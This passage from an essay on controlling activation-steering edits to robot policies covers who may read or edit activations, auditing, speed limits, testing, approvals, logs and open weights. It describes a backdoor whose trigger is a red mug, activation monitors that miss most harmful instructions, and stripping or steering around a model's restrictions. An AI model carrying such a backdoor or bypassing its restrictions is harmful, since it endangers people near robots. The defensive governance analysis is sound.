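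**The owner** has the best claim to decide what the robot does on their premises, and usually bears the cost when it stops. But owners aren't always the people at risk. A warehouse company could put its workers at risk by switching off an edit that makes the robot more cautious, in order to meet a delivery target. In a care home, the owner might want a robot to finish washing a resident who is pulling away. The owner's control therefore needs limits that the owner can't remove alone.

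**The on-site operator** can respond fastest and can see what a remote engineer can't, such as that a child has walked in or that the pan is full of soup. But the operator may be tired, in a hurry, or using a stolen login. Operators need a few clearly named edits, such as "put the object down nearby", rather than a slider for each of 4,096 neurons, which would be useless in an emergency and dangerous at other times.

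**An outside auditor** has less reason than the manufacturer to hide a problem. But auditors must see enough to find one, which conflicts with manufacturers' desire to protect trade secrets. Giving auditors write access to working robots would help the audit little and create another account for an intruder to steal.

**The state** could order a change to every robot of one model after a serious accident. It could also use a universal override to disable a political opponent's equipment or turn household robots into cameras. A government may not need its own override, because it can try to compel a manufacturer that controls access to a fleet to use that access. At a meeting in February 2026, Hegseth warned Anthropic that his department might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to compel it to supply Claude without its restrictions.

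One workable division gives each of them something different:

| Holder | Reading activations | Switching on an approved edit | Adding a new edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | On its own robots, or with the owner's consent | Not on a customer's robot | Tests and signs it |
| Owner | Yes | Yes | Accepts or refuses it |
| On-site operator | Sees only alarms | Yes | No |
| Auditor | Yes, under supervision | On a test copy | No |
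| State | During an investigation | No | Can ban an edit but not add one |

The main drawback is that the manufacturer and the owner can each block a useful edit. If the manufacturer went out of business, owners could not add any edits, so the sales contract should name an independent laboratory to take over testing and signing. Small owners with no technical staff would in practice accept whatever the manufacturer recommended. This division of control also gives the people who live or work around the robot no role except through the law or their employer.

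### How much should auditors see?

The Pentagon could test Claude without examining its internals. According to the Northern District of California, evaluators gave each new model prompts resembling real work and compared its answers with those of earlier models and humans. Judge Lin noted that the government's record contained no explanation of why such tests would miss hidden biases.

Backdoors suggest one reason to give auditors access to a robot's activations. In Zhao and colleagues' attack, the trigger is a red mug, so an auditor who tests only the robot's behavior will find nothing wrong unless a test puts a red mug on the table. Behavioral tests are still essential, because only they show what the robot does.

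With access to the internals, an auditor could do three more things. The simplest is to list every edit on the robot and run the same tasks with each one on and off. The auditor could also look for activations that change abruptly when a particular object appears, which is roughly how TrustVLA finds triggers. Finally, the auditor could make small activation edits on a copy of the policy to find out how close the robot is to failure. Only this last check needs write access, and it can be done without editing a robot in use.

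This access also has limits. Liu and colleagues point out that a VLA may have no separate representation of its plan or of the world, because a single network maps images to actions. They list finding better ways to observe such models as an open problem. Karne and Balaji's alarm also missed most harmful instructions, so an auditor who found nothing suspicious in the activations would have weak grounds for calling the robot safe.

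Audit results can also help an attacker, because a list of the most sensitive activations in a policy would save them the work of finding those activations. Auditors could test the policy on the manufacturer's premises, give the full results to the owner and the regulator, and publish only a summary. The manufacturer would then keep its trade secrets and would not have to send auditors a copy of the policy.

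### Edits that can only slow or hold

It's tempting to allow only edits that make a robot slower or hold it still. The difficulty is that nobody can guarantee this inside the network. Software outside the network would have to enforce the rule. It could run an unedited copy of the policy alongside the steered one and scale the steered command $v_s$ so that it's never faster than the unedited command $v_u$:

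$$v = v_s \cdot \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\lVert v_u\rVert}{\lVert v_s\rVert}\right).$$

If the unedited policy would move the arm at 0.2 metres per second and the steered one at 0.5, the software multiplies the steered command by 0.4, so the arm moves in the steered direction at the unedited policy's speed. A separate rule would have to keep the gripper closed.

But an operator with this software would rarely need steering to slow the arm, since the same software could scale down the unedited command. An edit that helps a robot find somewhere to put down a hot pan would be more useful, but it has to let the arm move and the gripper open at the right moment. A strict slow-or-hold rule would therefore exclude the most useful edits. The rule makes more sense as a default, with individually tested exceptions.

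### Limits on strength and testing

A fixed maximum steering strength would stop someone from setting a slider too high. The limit has to be set separately for each version of each policy, because a strength that is harmless on one can do serious damage on another.

Software also has to limit the combined edit. If an operator switches on two vectors of length 1, each at strength 5, and the angle between them is 60 degrees, the total has length

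$$\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2 + 2\times 5\times 5\times \cos 60^\circ} \approx 8.7,$$

well above the limit for either one. Even this total is only a rough guide to the effect, so the limit has to come from tests of the actual edits.

Testing activation edits quickly becomes time-consuming. If a robot completes 300 trials without a dangerous failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. At one minute per trial, running 300 trials for each of ten edits at a single strength takes 50 hours. Testing all 45 pairs of those edits the same way would take another 225 hours. A manufacturer could reasonably test ten edits and forbid combinations, but it couldn't test every combination on a panel that lets operators mix ten sliders freely.

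The signature on an approved vector should cover the policy version, steering strength and tasks the manufacturer tested. After a model update, the robot should reject the vector until someone repeats the tests. Otherwise a routine update could make a safe edit dangerous even though the vector itself hasn't changed. A second signature, from the owner, would confirm that the vector suits the site. For example, the manufacturer may have tested "put the object down nearby" on clear tables, but in a kitchen with a gas stove the robot could put the object on a lit burner.

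### Who has to agree, and for how long?

Requiring two people to approve a new edit is little burden, because installation is never urgent. If each person's account had a 2% chance of being stolen in a year and the thefts were independent, the chance of both being stolen would be 0.04%. In practice, thefts often aren't independent, since one fraudulent email can deceive two colleagues. The two people should therefore use separate devices and preferably work in different departments.

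The same rule would be dangerous for switching on an approved edit. An operator who sees the robot taking soup to the wrong table can't wait for a manager to answer the phone. One person should be able to start an approved edit, and anyone nearby should be able to press the emergency stop.

The second approver shouldn't be the manufacturer either, at least for edits made while the robot is in use, because needing a distant company's permission during a task gives the robot one more way to fail. One of the Pentagon's complaints about Anthropic was that it wanted an approval role in operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael based this on a meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic said the department would have to call it in real time to request an exception. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage restrictions.

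Edits should also expire, so that nobody leaves one on by accident. But if an edit that makes a robot put down a pan expires after two seconds, the original policy takes over again and may still carry the pan to the wrong table. When an edit expires mid-task, the robot should therefore switch to a fallback chosen for that task, such as a scripted hold. Only a person should be able to return control to the unedited policy.

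### Logs and incident reports

A useful log would record what was edited, the edit's strength, the policy version, the time and the person who switched the edit on. The log should be stored on a separate computer that the policy's operator can't alter. Liu and colleagues make a related recommendation for robots in general, that designers should track where information came from and what authority it carries.

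Recording every activation would be impractical. OpenVLA-OFT has about 2.5 million activations per layer, so with two bytes for each, 32 layers and two predictions a second, the robot would produce

$$2.5\times 10^6 \times 2 \times 32 \times 2 \approx 320\ \text{megabytes per second},$$

or more than a terabyte an hour. It's better to save the camera images, the instruction, the robot's joint positions and any random noise the policy started from. An investigator can then run the same policy again to reproduce the activations closely. Comparing the resulting movements with those the robot made could also reveal an edit missing from the log.

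Those images may show people's homes or workplaces, so access to the log needs rules too. The version of Claude for national-security customers is one possible example to follow. Its monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't change what Claude does. A robot's owner could likewise keep the full log and release part of it after an incident.

Incident reports would let one site learn from another, especially when many robots run the same policy. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a 24-hour warning for exploited flaws and severe security incidents, so an edit that fails without an attack might not require one. Owners should also report near misses to the manufacturer, including any edit that moved an arm in the wrong direction without hurting anyone. Manufacturers would be tempted to keep such reports quiet, but less so if a regulator or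 an independent safety body also received a copy.

### Robots with open weights

None of these controls constrains someone who runs the policy's weights on their own computer. OpenVLA and several other policies in the steering studies are available to download. Anyone with a suitable graphics card can add a vector, raise its strength or delete the code that checks for a signature. Neither the manufacturer nor a state can withdraw a copy that someone has already saved.

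The limit applies only to the computer that runs the policy. An arm's manufacturer can still enforce maximum speed and force in the arm's own controller, whatever policy sends the commands. A hospital or factory can require proof that a robot is running approved software before letting it operate. These measures would do little to stop an owner who builds an arm from parts, but they would cover most commercial robots.

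An owner who substantially modifies a robot in the EU must still have it reassessed, whether or not the weights are public. Enforcement is harder, because an inspector may not know about an edit until after an accident. A company with premises, insurance and employees who might complain might comply just to avoid an investigation, but that threat would matter much less to someone who intends to hurt people.

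Open weights also reduce the manufacturer's control over its customers. An owner can hire any auditor, keep using a tested version indefinitely and remove an edit that the manufacturer wants to keep. A government worried about a supplier's restrictions could train them away or steer around them. It could also search for backdoors without the supplier's permission, though it couldn't be sure of finding them all. That independence may matter more than the manufacturer's control when a robot is used in national defence. The case for building limits into the arm itself is stronger for robots sold to the public, because any buyer may also be able to change the robot's policy.
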